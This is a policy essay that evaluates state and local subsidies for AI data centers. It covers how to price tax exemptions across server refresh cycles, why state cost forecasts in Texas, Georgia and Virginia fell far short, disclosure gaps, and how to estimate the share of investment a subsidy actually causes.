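# Evaluating public subsidies for AI data centers: what the megaproject and infrastructure finance record shows

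## Forms of public support for AI data centers and why infrastructure history bears on them

A data center is a building full of computer servers and the power supply, cooling and network links that keep them running. An AI data center holds mostly specialized processors that train AI models or run them for users. Some are hyperscale sites, which a cloud or AI company builds for its own computing, and others are colocation sites, whose owners lease space to tenants. Governments subsidize both, mostly through tax breaks and sometimes through cheap power, loans, land or direct investment. Anyone who has to approve, audit or oppose such a deal needs to judge whether the public gets more than it gives, counting only benefits that would not have happened without the subsidy.

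Equipment and software make up more of a data center's cost than land and buildings do. Virginia requires every operator that claims its data center tax exemption to report its spending, and the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) totals the figures. Operators reported investing $48.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. Of this, $33.2 billion (68 percent) went to exempt equipment and software, including servers, network gear, chillers and backup generators, and $14.3 billion went to land, site work and buildings. The state did not check these figures, and they cover ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, but the gap is large enough that modest errors would not change which category is larger.

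Equipment is also the part of a data center that owners replace soonest. The department uses a five-year refresh cycle, which it calls an industry rule of thumb, though it notes that more companies are extending the cycle. The building shell and the power connection last far longer. The connection is often so large that a utility must build substations and lines, and sometimes power plants, to serve a single customer.

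A data center employs few people once it is built. *State Responses to Data Center Growth* (Miller, 2026), a briefing from the National Conference of State Legislatures, puts the permanent staff at roughly 10 to 20, compared with as many as 1,500 workers during construction. Virginia's operators employed 9,395 people in fiscal 2025 and added 1,610 jobs that year, which works out to about $30 million of investment per added job. The jobs added over fiscal 2024 and 2025 do pay well, with an average salary of nearly $120,000.

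### The main forms of support

The most common form of support is the sales and use tax exemption, which lets a qualifying data center buy its equipment tax-free. (Use tax applies to goods bought elsewhere and brought into the state.) Miller counted 37 states with dedicated data center incentives in February 2026, and all of them had this exemption. Of these states, 32 require a minimum investment, ranging from $5 million to $500 million, but only 17 require new jobs, with minimums of 5 to 50. Illinois is fairly typical. An operator and its tenants must invest $250 million within 60 months and create 20 jobs, according to Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026). In return, they pay no sales tax on servers, software, electrical systems, climate control or building materials for up to 20 years, Fortune (2026) reported.

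A property tax abatement reduces or waives the tax on a specific project's land, building or equipment for a set number of years. The company often agrees to make a smaller fixed payment instead, called a payment in lieu of taxes.

Power arrangements are more varied. A utility may offer a large customer a special rate, or it may build grid equipment for the site and spread part of the cost across all customers' bills. MultiState's *State Data Center Policy 101* (2025) describes a 2025 South Carolina law that authorizes special rates. Miller counts eleven states that exempt data centers' electricity from sales tax.

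With a public loan, the government lends the project money, usually on easier terms than a bank would offer. With a guarantee, it promises to repay a private lender if the borrower cannot. Governments can also sell or lease public land below its market price, or buy an ownership stake in the project.

The federal government also offers a tax break that is open to businesses generally. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and networking gear in the first year (Robinson 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*). The deduction postpones tax rather than canceling it, and states and counties cannot bargain over it.

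| Form of support | Who decides | Who bears the loss if the project disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and use tax exemption | State legislature; a state agency usually signs the agreement | State taxpayers, and local ones where the exemption reaches local sales tax |
| Property tax abatement | County or city, within limits in state law | Local taxpayers and services, often including schools |
| Power arrangement | Utility regulator; the legislature for electricity tax breaks | The utility's other customers, sometimes its shareholders |
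| Loan or guarantee | Usually the national government, sometimes a state | Taxpayers of the government that lends or guarantees |
| Public land or investment | The government that owns the land or puts in the money | That government's taxpayers |

Different forms of support lose public money in different circumstances. A sales tax exemption costs the state nothing if a company abandons its plans and buys no servers. It is expensive when the company buys a lot of equipment that it would have bought in the same place without the exemption. Loans and grid connections expose the public to losses when the project fails. A deal that combines several forms can therefore lose public money whether the project succeeds or fails. A legislature, a county and a regulator may each approve one part of the deal, so quite possibly nobody has reviewed all of it.

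Some dispute that the sales tax exemption is a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, points out that states generally exempt manufacturers' machinery as an ordinary part of the sales tax, and that only Nevada requires investment or jobs from manufacturers in return. On this view, states corrected an inconsistency when they exempted servers. This argument has some merit as a matter of tax design. But legislatures wrote the data center exemptions as incentives, with thresholds and agreements, and defend them on the grounds that they attract investment, so it is fair to ask whether they do.

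### Where the states stand in late 2026

Of the 38 states with a dedicated data center incentive, 28 considered cutting or ending it this year, according to a Bloomberg Tax study summarized in Georgia CEO's *Bloomberg Tax Report Examines Growing Debate Over State Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that favors repeal, counts somewhat differently. Its *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) reports that 40 states give some subsidy, 25 saw bills to restrict it, and eight passed one. Only Maine repealed everything, and *Multistate Monitor — States diverge on data center tax incentives* (Leddy, 2026) reports that Maine's law applies to data centers that start operating on or after August 1, 2026.

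The other new laws were narrower. *Data centers dominated 2026 session* (Priest, 2026) reports that Arizona's budget froze the state's exemption through 2029. Governor Katie Hobbs had first wanted to abolish it, according to MultiState. Alabama tightened its time limits, and Oregon paused its subsidies pending a study. Acting on their own, the governors of Illinois, Ohio and Massachusetts stopped new awards under their states' data center programs, and Nebraska's governor closed the state's main business incentive program to data centers. CBPP warns that such pauses are less durable than a statute. New York's governor instead imposed a one-year moratorium on building new facilities that use 50 megawatts or more.

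The sharpest fight was in Virginia, where the state Senate proposed ending the exemption on January 1, 2027, eight years ahead of schedule, Virginia Business reported. Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats replied that early repeal would amount to breaking a contract, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. On June 22, lawmakers passed a budget that left the exemption unchanged but taxed the industry's electricity, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

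Virginia kept its data center tax exemption but added an electricity consumption tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028, with total collections capped at $600 million a year (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). Operators would reach that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equivalent to a constant draw of about 6.2 gigawatts. Even then, the tax would recover less than half of the exemption's cost to the state, which Virginia Business put at about $1.6 billion for fiscal 2025. The arrangement may not last, since a legislative subcommittee has until December 15, 2026 to recommend what to do about the exemption.

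Late in the year, Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, proposed ending his state's last exemption for new data centers. The plan is part of his 2027–29 budget and needs the legislature's approval. Robinson reports that it should bring in more than $25 million a year. Lawmakers had already ended the exemption for replacement servers, which was worth more than twice as much to the industry. Ferguson's office expected that change to bring in $60 million a year.

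Several large programs are still in play:

- In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott wants the 2027 legislature to repeal an exemption that will cost $3.2 billion over two years, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Legislative analysts had originally projected "no significant fiscal impact," as Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Texas Data Center Tax Exemption Faces Serious Legislative Risk*, recall.
- Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke its exemption, with support from both parties, as told in Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). Both chambers passed repeal language that month, but by mid-September none had reached the governor, according to Direct Message News' *Pennsylvania is on track to forgo close to $2 billion by 2031* (2026).
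- North Carolina lawmakers agreed in July on a budget that would end only the tax break on electricity, worth about $20 million a year, and keep at least two others, as Skibell (2026), in *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax*, reported.
- In Wisconsin, both major-party candidates for governor supported ending the exemption, according to The Madison Focal's *Wisconsin data center tax break entered law through 2023 budget amendment* (2026).

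Kentucky, by contrast, created an exemption in 2024 and widened it in 2025, with investment thresholds ranging from $25 million in small counties to $450 million in the largest.

Most of this year's restrictions apply to future projects. Companies largely keep the agreements they already have, though Warner and Thornton expect the Texas legislature to target existing projects too. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told E&E News that investors need to know the rules years ahead and that changing them partway through damages a state's market. He has a point, and it is also a reason for caution at the outset. If a government cannot fairly withdraw a promise for 10 or 20 years, it should get the terms right before making it.

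### Why the infrastructure record is relevant

Governments have made promises of this kind before, to railways, toll roads, telecom networks, power plants, factories and stadiums. In a letter accompanying the state's biennial report, Virginia's economic development agency says current infrastructure spending is the highest as a share of the economy since the railroad boom of the 1880s.

AI data centers resemble earlier infrastructure projects partly because someone spends a large sum on a fixed site before knowing how much it will be used, and can recover little of the money if the forecast is wrong. The forecasts tend to come from people who want the project. In Virginia, the agency that recruits data centers also runs the model that measures the return on their tax exemption. Outside academics have reviewed the model, and nothing suggests bad faith, but an auditor would still want a second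 opinion. The commitments are also long, and Virginia's exemption can run to 2050 for operators that invest and hire enough. That is five server replacement cycles from now, and no one can confidently predict what a server will cost then or how many will be needed.

Data centers also differ from public infrastructure, and some of the differences favor them. The owner of a private data center usually pays if it runs over budget, whereas taxpayers usually pay for overruns on a public railway. Taxpayers are still partly exposed, because the value of a sales tax exemption grows with the owner's spending. If the servers cost 20 percent more than planned, the state forgoes 20 percent more revenue. Builders' estimates should also be better for data centers, because companies build them in series to similar designs, whereas a tunnel or a nuclear plant may be nearly one of a kind. The record of finished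 projects can settle whether they are.

The effect of the equipment's short life is harder to judge. It limits how much an owner can lose on any one purchase and lets the owner adapt as demand changes, but it also gives the owner a chance to leave every few years. Under the assumptions in Virginia's model, a data center could become obsolete and close if its owner stopped replacing the machines. A substation built to serve it for decades would then have no customer. In this respect, a data center may be a worse risk than a toll road, which stays in place and keeps carrying some traffic.

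### Four measures and the order of the evaluation

Four terms recur in any evaluation, and a hypothetical case helps define them. Suppose a state and a county support a data center estimated to cost $2 billion.

The **but-for share** is the fraction of subsidized investment that would not have come to the area without the subsidy. If the company would have built three-quarters of the project there anyway, the share is 25 percent, and the government has waived tax on the whole project to gain a quarter of it.

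The estimated effect on revenue depends heavily on this share. Virginia's report uses 90 percent, from a 2019 estimate by the legislature's audit commission, and concludes that without the exemption state and local governments would have lost nearly $1.3 billion in net revenue over five years. By the same arithmetic, the exemption's advantage disappears at about 75 percent, and at 50 percent the governments would have been some $2.2 billion better off without it.

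A **cost overrun** is actual cost minus estimated cost, as a percentage of the estimate. If the $2 billion project ends up costing $2.6 billion, the overrun is 30 percent. An overrun figure has to include the date of the estimate, since promoters revise their estimates during the project. The same project is only 4 percent over a revised estimate of $2.5 billion made halfway through construction.

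A **benefit shortfall** is the amount by which a project's actual use or benefit falls below the forecast the government relied on to approve it. If a county expected 50 permanent jobs and got 30, the shortfall is 20 jobs, or 40 percent.

A **stranded cost** is the unrecovered cost of an asset whose expected customer does not arrive, uses less than planned or leaves. Suppose a utility spends $100 million on a substation and lines for a data center and plans to recover the money in equal annual amounts over 20 years. If the company leaves after six years, somebody still has to pay the remaining $70 million.

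An evaluation can then proceed in this order:

1. List everything the public gives, from every level of government, and put a price on it.
2. Estimate the but-for share.
3. Measure the local jobs, income and tax revenue that the project brings, and credit the subsidy only with its share.
4. Correct the promised cost and opening date with reference class forecasting, which means adjusting them by the outcomes of comparable finished projects.
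5. Test whether demand for the computing will last as long as the public commitment.
6. Find out who pays for grid equipment if the data center uses less power than planned, and whether a large-load tariff (rates and contract terms for very large customers only) protects everyone else.
7. Price any loan or guarantee at its credit subsidy cost, the expected lifetime cost to the government in today's money, and value any ownership stake.
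8. Check what happened when other subsidized companies missed their promises.
9. Write the conditions, paying after verified results where possible (pay-for-performance) and otherwise securing a right to repayment (a clawback).

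## Listing and pricing everything the public gives

The price of a subsidy package is the revenue governments forgo, plus the cost of any land, public works or services they provide. Forgone revenue is the tax the project would owe under the ordinary rules on what it actually buys and owns. Whether the company would have come anyway is a separate estimate and does not affect this price.

### Making the list

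The state's contribution is usually the best known, but it may not be the largest. The American Economic Liberties Project (2025), an anti-monopoly group, reports that Apple received $214 million for a data center in Iowa, mostly from the city of Waukee. An evaluator should therefore ask the state, county, city, school district and any water or road district what each waives, builds or sells cheaply.

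A county can lose revenue under a state agreement it never signed. LeRoy and Tarczynska (2025) explain in *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control* that when a state certifies a data center for a sales tax exemption, the certificate usually covers the local share of the tax as well. They write for Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies and wants states to cancel these exemptions. Smaller tax breaks are also easy to miss. Mississippi exempts data center profits from income tax, and Illinois gives a 20 percent income tax credit on construction wages, according to Hong (2026) in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*.

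Each kind of concession has its own price:

- For a tax or fee, it is the ordinary charge minus whatever the company will still pay, including any payment in lieu of taxes.
- For land, it is the market value minus the sale price or rent.
- For roads, water mains and sewers, it is the construction cost minus the company's contribution and anything the government would have built regardless.
- For water and other services, it is the yearly cost of supply minus the charges the company pays.

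Power discounts, loans and guarantees belong on the list too, although pricing them takes other methods.

Taxes that the project will pay count as benefits, so they do not belong on the list. The government that collects them may not be the one that gives the subsidy. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia’s sales tax breaks for data centers tally more than $2.5 billion* (2026), Christopher Kimm, an executive at the data center operator Equinix, says that Georgia's sales tax exemption in effect swaps state sales tax for local property tax. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) gives his claim some support. It describes a representative complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, with a property tax bill of $33.6 million. Local governments would waive $5.9 million and collect the rest. But the state cannot spend a county's property tax,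 so the list needs a separate line for each government.

### Present value and the refresh cycle

Some concessions come at the start and others arrive over decades. To add them up, an evaluator enters each one in the year it occurs and converts it to present value:

PV = C₀ + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C_T/(1 + r)^T

Here C is the total conceded in each year, r is the discount rate and T is the last year of the deal. The government's long-term borrowing rate is a sensible starting point for r, since a government has to borrow the revenue it waives, raise it elsewhere or do without it. A high rate makes deals look cheap if most of their costs fall in later years.

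Suppose again that a data center costs $2 billion, of which $1.4 billion is exempt equipment, about the proportion that Virginia's operators report. Servers and network gear cost $1 billion and last five years, and power and cooling equipment costs $400 million and lasts for the whole deal. The state sales tax is 4 percent and the local sales tax is 3 percent, and the exemption runs for 20 years. The owner replaces the servers in years 5, 10 and 15 at the same price. The county also abates $8 million of property tax a year for ten years and builds a road and water main. The city sells the land for $5 million less than it is worth.

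| Concession | When | Total before discounting | Present value at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sales tax | Years 0, 5, 10 and 15 | $176 million | $138 million |
| Local sales tax | Years 0, 5, 10 and 15 | $132 million | $104 million |
| Property tax abatement | Years 1 to 10 | $80 million | $65 million |
| Road and water main | Year 0 | $15 million | $15 million |
| Land discount | Year 0 | $5 million | $5 million |
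| Total | | $408 million | $327 million |

The sales tax exemption on the first purchase of equipment costs $98 million. The three refreshes add another $144 million in present value, so an estimate that ends when the data center opens leaves out more than half of the exemption's cost. An analyst who counted only the state's share of the first purchase would report $56 million, about a sixth of the package.

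How often the owner replaces the servers affects the total more than the discount rate does. Raising the discount rate to 7 percent lowers the total from $327 million to $285 million. Replacing the servers every three years instead of five raises the original total to $467 million. If the five-year cycle holds but each new generation costs 20 percent more than the last, the total is $387 million. The total could also be lower, because the public gives up no further sales tax if the owner closes the site or keeps old machines running. An evaluator should show a range and state the assumptions behind it.

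A three-year cycle is plausible for AI. In *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union, Walczak (2026) expects a cutting-edge data center to replace its servers within three years and use the old ones for easier work for another two or three. He opposes taxing this equipment, but the figures he cites show why the price of a sales tax exemption should include replacement servers. In a model he built for the Tax Foundation, a $1 billion data center without an exemption would owe $58.3 million in sales tax in its first year and an average of $9.7 million a year after that. About six years of the later payments would equal the first-year bill.

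Wisconsin's Legislative Fiscal Bureau expected the state to lose $1.5 billion on four planned projects during construction and $269 million a year afterward, according to AutoInformed's summary of a 2026 Good Jobs First analysis. Wisconsin's exemption has no time limit, but the first 20 years of the recurring loss, discounted at 4 percent, would be worth about $3.7 billion when construction ends.

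Estimates made at signing also leave out expansion. In 2014, Ohio gave Amazon a full sales tax exemption that could last through 2055 and estimated its cost at $77 million. Zach Schiller of Policy Matters Ohio, which opposes the subsidies, told Bloomberg Tax that the state could forgo 20 times as much with the buildings Amazon has added since (*Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*). His figure is a projection over four decades, but the original estimate covered a much smaller project than the agreement allows.

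### How state forecasts failed

When Texas created its exemption in 2013, lawmakers expected to lose at most $14 million in the next two-year budget. *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits* (Gainey, 2026) reports that the state now projects a loss of more than $3 billion for 2028–29. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports that the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, so the original forecast may have been roughly right for the earlier period it covered.

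The clearer failure came in February 2023, when the Texas comptroller's office projected a cost of about $130 million for fiscal 2025. In January 2025, the office raised that estimate to $1 billion. The cost had already passed the first projection in 2023, when it exceeded $150 million.

Georgia's estimate was off by more, and the error showed up sooner. In May 2025, the state expected to waive about $327 million in fiscal 2026 under two tax exemptions, one for large data centers and one for bulk purchases of computer equipment by technology companies. Eight months later, the governor's budget office put the figure at $2.5 billion.

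The earlier estimate came from the *Georgia Tax Expenditure Report for FY 2026* (2025), prepared by Georgia State University's Fiscal Research Center. The report's figures for both exemptions come from a 2024 bill analysis and grow by a steady 10 to 14 percent a year. The center gave both the data and the estimates its top reliability grade, class A. That grade depends on whether the data relate specifically to the tax break and to Georgia taxpayers, and it does not measure how far a young industry might depart from its trend.

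Virginia had trouble both predicting the cost of its exemption and measuring it afterward. The state first estimated the fiscal 2022 cost at $81 million. A year later, using a new method, it raised that estimate to $411 million. By fiscal 2025 the cost had reached $1.6 billion, which Bloomberg Tax puts at about 16 times the early annual projections.

Illinois companies reported exemptions worth $10 million in 2020 and about $370 million in 2023. Because these amounts are for different years, they show rapid growth but not necessarily a bad forecast. The number of approved projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024.

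All of these programs are open-ended entitlements. Every company that qualifies can claim the exemption, and the cost depends on how much those companies buy, whereas a grant program stops when the money the legislature approved runs out. LeRoy and Tarczynska found in 2025 that no state capped what one facility could save or what the whole program could cost in a year. Most states had also set their eligibility thresholds when data centers were much smaller, so nearly every new one qualifies.

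The sites then grew, and AI operators began filling them with graphics processors, which cost more than ordinary server chips and use several times as much electricity. Some states exempt that electricity from tax too. These changes multiply one another. If a state gets twice as many data centers, each twice as large, and equipment costs twice as much per square foot, the waived tax rises eightfold, not counting replacement servers. A forecaster who adds 12 percent to last year's cost will miss nearly all of that increase.

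A better method is to build the forecast from individual projects, as Wisconsin's fiscal bureau did. The budget office would take each certified project's planned purchases and opening date, apply the tax rate and add later equipment replacements. It would still have to guess at unannounced projects, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

### Reconciling figures that disagree

Published costs for the same state can differ severalfold even when all are correct, because they cover different taxes or years. Georgia is a good case to practice on.

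| Published amount | Period | Exemptions covered | Whose revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $327 million | Fiscal 2026, estimated in May 2025 | Data center and computer equipment | State and local |
| $2.5 billion | Fiscal 2026, estimated in early 2026 | Data center and computer equipment | State and local |
| $474 million | 2025 | Data center only | State |
| $625 million | Calendar 2026 | Data center only | State |
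| $145 million | 2026 | Computer equipment only | State |

To compare them, first remove local revenue from the $2.5 billion. Good Jobs First puts the local loss for fiscal 2026 at $1.1 billion, which leaves about $1.4 billion for the state. Then combine the state-only figures. Georgia's fiscal 2026 ran from July 2025 to June 2026, so averaging the two data center figures gives about $550 million, and the computer equipment exemption brings the total to roughly $700 million. (The state auditor labels the $474 million as fiscal 2025 and a later fiscal note labels it as calendar 2025, but this changes little.)

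The budget office's figure is still twice the one from the state's evaluations. Differences in scope do not explain the gap, so the two presumably rest on different methods or data. Until the state explains it, Georgia's annual loss is best treated as somewhere between $700 million and $1.4 billion, plus local losses. Both figures also include some companies that use the computer equipment exemption but are not data centers.

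Virginia's figures also need careful reading because they vary by source and by which governments' losses they count. For fiscal 2023, a legislative audit found that the state lost $683 million and that state, local and regional losses together came to $929 million. The state's annual financial report showed $750 million.

Forgone revenue also differs from the money a state would gain by repealing an exemption, because companies may respond by investing less or claiming a different exemption. The Georgia Office of Planning and Budget's *Fiscal Note for Senate Bill 408 (LC 59 0253)* (2026) estimates that 82 percent of the equipment exempt under the data center program would also qualify under the computer equipment program. Ending only the data center exemption at the start of 2027 would therefore bring the state $96 million to $137 million in fiscal 2028. Closing both exemptions to data centers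 would bring in $543 million to $775 million, according to the office's companion note.

Data centers in Georgia could keep a tax break even after the data center exemption ends. That exemption expires in 2031, and a separate one for computer equipment expires in 2028. If lawmakers extended only the computer equipment exemption, data centers would switch to it, according to a University of Georgia study described by Tagami (2026) in *Computer equipment tax break yields little return for Georgia*. An evaluator should list every exemption a project could use but count the tax on each purchase only once.

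### Whether the exemption is a subsidy at all

Walczak bases the National Taxpayers Union's comparison with factories on the principle that a sales tax should fall on what households consume, not on what businesses use to produce it. If a state taxes both a baker's oven and the bread, the customer pays both taxes, because the price of the bread includes the tax on the oven. Economists call this tax pyramiding and mostly dislike it. On this view, a server is production equipment like the oven, so the state gives nothing away by leaving it untaxed. Walczak therefore denies that Ohio lost any revenue when its data centers grew faster than expected.

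Good Jobs First starts from the tax that companies would otherwise owe. LeRoy and Tarczynska call data center companies the end users of their equipment and treat the waived tax as state spending. They say they know of no other kind of state spending that is as out of control.

Georgia's Fiscal Research Center lists every exemption written into the sales tax law as a tax expenditure, because the state could have provided the same help as a grant. But it also warns that a well-designed sales tax would not apply to business inputs.

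One way to test the two positions is to look at how states tax other industries' equipment. By Walczak's count, 41 of the 45 states with a sales tax exempt manufacturing machinery by right, without requiring an agreement or job target. Texas forgoes $11.5 billion a year in tax on property used in manufacturing, far more than on data centers. Georgia's manufacturing exemption, which also covers energy and materials, cost the state an estimated $4.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Anyone who counts data center exemptions in these states as spending should also count the manufacturing exemptions.

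The comparison differs in other states. Mississippi taxes manufacturing machinery at 1.5 percent and fully exempts qualifying data centers for ten years, so data centers' tax is lower by 1.5 percent of the price. California charges manufacturers a reduced state rate of about 3.3 percent and data centers the full 7.25 percent. Hawaii and South Dakota tax both at the full rate, so a data center exemption there would favor data centers over manufacturers.

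Walczak concludes that 39 states treat data center equipment worse than manufacturing equipment. Often the only difference is that the data center company must sign an agreement and meet a threshold, which he concedes hyperscale operators can often do easily. Once they qualify, they generally pay nothing on their equipment, the same as a factory.

Factories are also the comparison most favorable to his case, since many other businesses pay sales tax on at least some of their equipment. In Georgia, a small company that buys the same servers for its own office generally spends too little to qualify for either exemption. The pyramiding argument applies to that company as much as to a hyperscale operator, so it supports exempting business equipment generally more strongly than it supports exempting only the largest buyers.

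Pyramiding also requires that the state tax the final product. Some data center services, such as free search and social media, have no price to tax. Walczak estimates that these make up about 15 percent of output, though he admits that nobody has a precise figure, and argues that taxing every server would be a crude way to tax them. That seems right, but exempting the servers means that part of what data centers produce escapes the sales tax altogether.

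An evaluation should report the total both ways. In the worked case above, the package costs $327 million measured against the full sales tax, or $85 million if the state exempts manufacturers by right and the evaluator accepts that as the standard. Both totals include the property tax abatement, land discount and public works, because the argument about sales tax does not affect them.

The choice of standard also affects what supporters have to prove. They need to show that the exemption attracted companies if they defend it as an incentive, but not if they defend it as normal tax treatment. Either way, the budget office needs an accurate forecast of the revenue the state won't collect, because the state can't spend that money.

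### What governments have to disclose

In 2015, the Governmental Accounting Standards Board, a private body that sets reporting standards for American state and local governments, issued Statement No. 77 on tax abatements. The statement defines a tax abatement as an agreement in which a government gives up property or other tax revenue and a company promises to do something in return, such as invest or hire. Governments that follow the board's standards must disclose the revenue lost each year in a note to their annual financial report.

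Good Jobs First believes that data center sales tax exemptions meet this definition, and most of them involve an agreement with conditions. The definition fits less well where a state exempts data center equipment by right, as New York and West Virginia do, because the company promises nothing in return.

The group's April 2026 study found that 14 states do not report how much they lose to data center tax breaks, and it considers most of these omissions violations of the standard. States Newsroom's *Many states don’t report losses from data center tax breaks, study says* (2026) lists the states: Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Mississippi, Missouri, North Carolina, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Utah.

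Confidentiality rules can hide the cost of a large subsidy when only a few very large companies use it. In 2024, Indiana's legislative staff could not publish a cost because so few companies had claimed the exemption that a total might have revealed a taxpayer's private information. The state later disclosed that it had lost $655 million as of 2025, with more than 83 percent of that year's benefit going to Amazon. Iowa did publish its cost, but only once every five years, and its 2020 figure of about $150 million predates the AI boom.

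Even a state that complies may leave out much of what an evaluator needs. The required note covers only the revenue lost in the year just ended, so it gives no total for a 20-year promise. The state also doesn't have to name the companies in the note. Business Report's *State subsidies for data centers are often concealed* reports that only 11 of 36 states with data center subsidies disclose who receives them.

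Local losses are the hardest to find. In 2025, LeRoy and Tarczynska found only three states that regularly separated local losses from state losses: Georgia, Tennessee and Washington. Georgia's school districts could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a watchdog study covered in *Georgia’s building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026). Good Jobs First wants every state to publish the loss for each local government and to fill in the missing years back to fiscal 2017. It cites the Nevada controller's reports as a model, according to WRHI (2026).

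Where no official figure exists, an evaluator can multiply the project's equipment budget by the combined sales tax rate, then add the tax on later equipment refreshes, as in the worked case. A legislator can also request an estimate, as a state senator did when Wisconsin's fiscal bureau estimated the subsidy for the state's four projects.

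## Estimating how much investment the subsidy causes

Once an evaluator has priced a package, the next step is to estimate the but-for share, which nobody can observe directly.

A short formula shows why it matters so much. Let R be the tax that governments collect from subsidized projects, C the tax they waive and b the but-for share. Without the subsidy, a fraction 1 − b of the projects would still have come, and would have paid the full R + C. The gain from the subsidy is therefore:

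Gain = R − (1 − b)(R + C) = bR − (1 − b)C

The second form is easier to read. Governments gain the taxes paid by projects that the subsidy attracted, and they lose the waived tax on projects that would have come anyway. The two balance when:

b = C/(R + C)

Suppose a group of data centers pays $50 million in tax and avoids another $50 million. Governments break even if the subsidy caused 50 percent of the investment. They gain $40 million if the true share is 90 percent and lose $40 million on the same projects if it is 10 percent.

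### How analysts estimate the share

The easiest method is to ask companies. A Washington State work group listed clean, reliable and affordable power first among the factors that matter most to developers, and tax incentives second (Washington State Department of Revenue, 2025). In Virginia, the legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC) interviewed industry representatives for *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), and all of them said the state's tax exemption tipped the balance when competing sites had similar costs. For JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), representatives said unanimously that letting the exemption expire would make it harder to attract and keep data centers.

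These company representatives have an interest in the answer, since their companies keep the money if legislators believe them. They also gave JLARC a ranking, which can't be converted into a but-for share, the share of investment that would not have happened without the exemption. But the 2019 interviews suggest that the exemption matters when other costs are about equal. If so, the but-for share depends on how often companies face such a close choice.

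A second method, which produced Virginia's 90 percent figure, compares the size of the subsidy with the company's costs. JLARC's consultants at the University of Virginia estimated that the exemption was worth 21 percent of the operating costs of the data centers using it over 20 years. They then applied a scale by Timothy Bartik, an economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, that converts an incentive's share of costs into an effect on business decisions. At 21 percent, the scale attributed "up to 90 percent" of the data centers' economic activity to the exemption. The consultants warned that this estimate left out other reasons for choosing a site.

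The words "up to" soon disappeared. JLARC used 90 percent as its working assumption, and Georgia's evaluators borrowed it in 2022. In December 2025, the head of Virginia's economic development agency wrote that JLARC had estimated the share at more than 90 percent. (According to the Virginia Department of Taxation, a more recent JLARC analysis did go as high as 100 percent.)

The 21 percent is also doubtful as a measure of what the exemption saves. Virginia's operators avoid a tax of about 6 percent on the equipment they buy, so the exemption cannot be worth more than about 6 percent of any total that includes the equipment. The 21 percent must leave out the equipment, which is most of what a data center costs. Leaving it out would matter little for a business that spends mainly on wages, but it makes a data center's tax break look several times larger than it is. JLARC also compared the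 exemption with capital investment and found that it cost the state $33 per $1,000 invested, or 3.3 percent.

Statistical studies compare places or periods with different incentives, so they don't have to rely on what companies say. The crudest comparison is of one state before and after a change. In Virginia, data center investment rose after the legislature widened the exemption in 2012 and again in 2016. But cloud computing was growing everywhere at the time, and JLARC called the pattern only suggestive. JLARC also found that 28 percent of the announced investment came from data centers that did not appear to use the exemption.

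Better studies compare many places. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies. He concluded that typical incentives are decisive for between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them, and that many of the studies overestimate the effect. The median estimate was 12.7 percent. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* reports that the average incentive package has a slightly positive net benefit at that share.

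Both the 90 percent estimate and some of the lowest estimates are therefore based on Bartik's work. They are compatible in principle, because a very large incentive should change more decisions than a typical one. But if the data center exemption is worth only a few percent of a project's cost, it is much closer to a typical incentive than to a very large one.

The most direct evidence comes from governments that refuse subsidies. Google went ahead with a project in Minnesota without the tax break first requested, but on a smaller scale. If Google built less because it didn't get the tax break, the subsidy would have caused the investment that Google cut, but if Google had other reasons, the subsidy would have caused no extra investment.

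A case in Washington State points the other way, though not conclusively. ProPublica reported that Yahoo and Microsoft stopped work on data center expansions after officials ruled that they did not qualify for a tax deferral for rural manufacturers. In 2008, the governor proposed a rebate for data centers. The companies clearly cared about the tax, but a company that expects lawmakers to give way has good reason to stop work even if it doesn't intend to leave. Washington created an exemption in 2010, so we don't know what the companies would have done without one.

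A gap in that exemption later created a small natural experiment. According to Washington JLARC's *Data Center Equipment* (2016), projects that began construction between July 2011 and March 2012 did not qualify, while those just before and after did. A drop in construction starts during those nine months would not prove that the exemption worked, because builders could have been waiting for it to return.

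Dwayne Yancey, a columnist at Cardinal News in Virginia, argues that the only sure test is to end the tax break and see whether data centers keep coming. The repeals and pauses of 2026 will begin that test.

### Whether data centers respond like other businesses

Bartik's range describes incentives for businesses in general, and data centers could be more responsive to incentives. They deliver their service over fiber, so some can locate almost anywhere. According to JLARC's 2024 study, a site for training AI models may not need to be near its users. Data centers also buy unusually large amounts of taxable equipment, so a sales tax exemption is worth more to them than to most employers.

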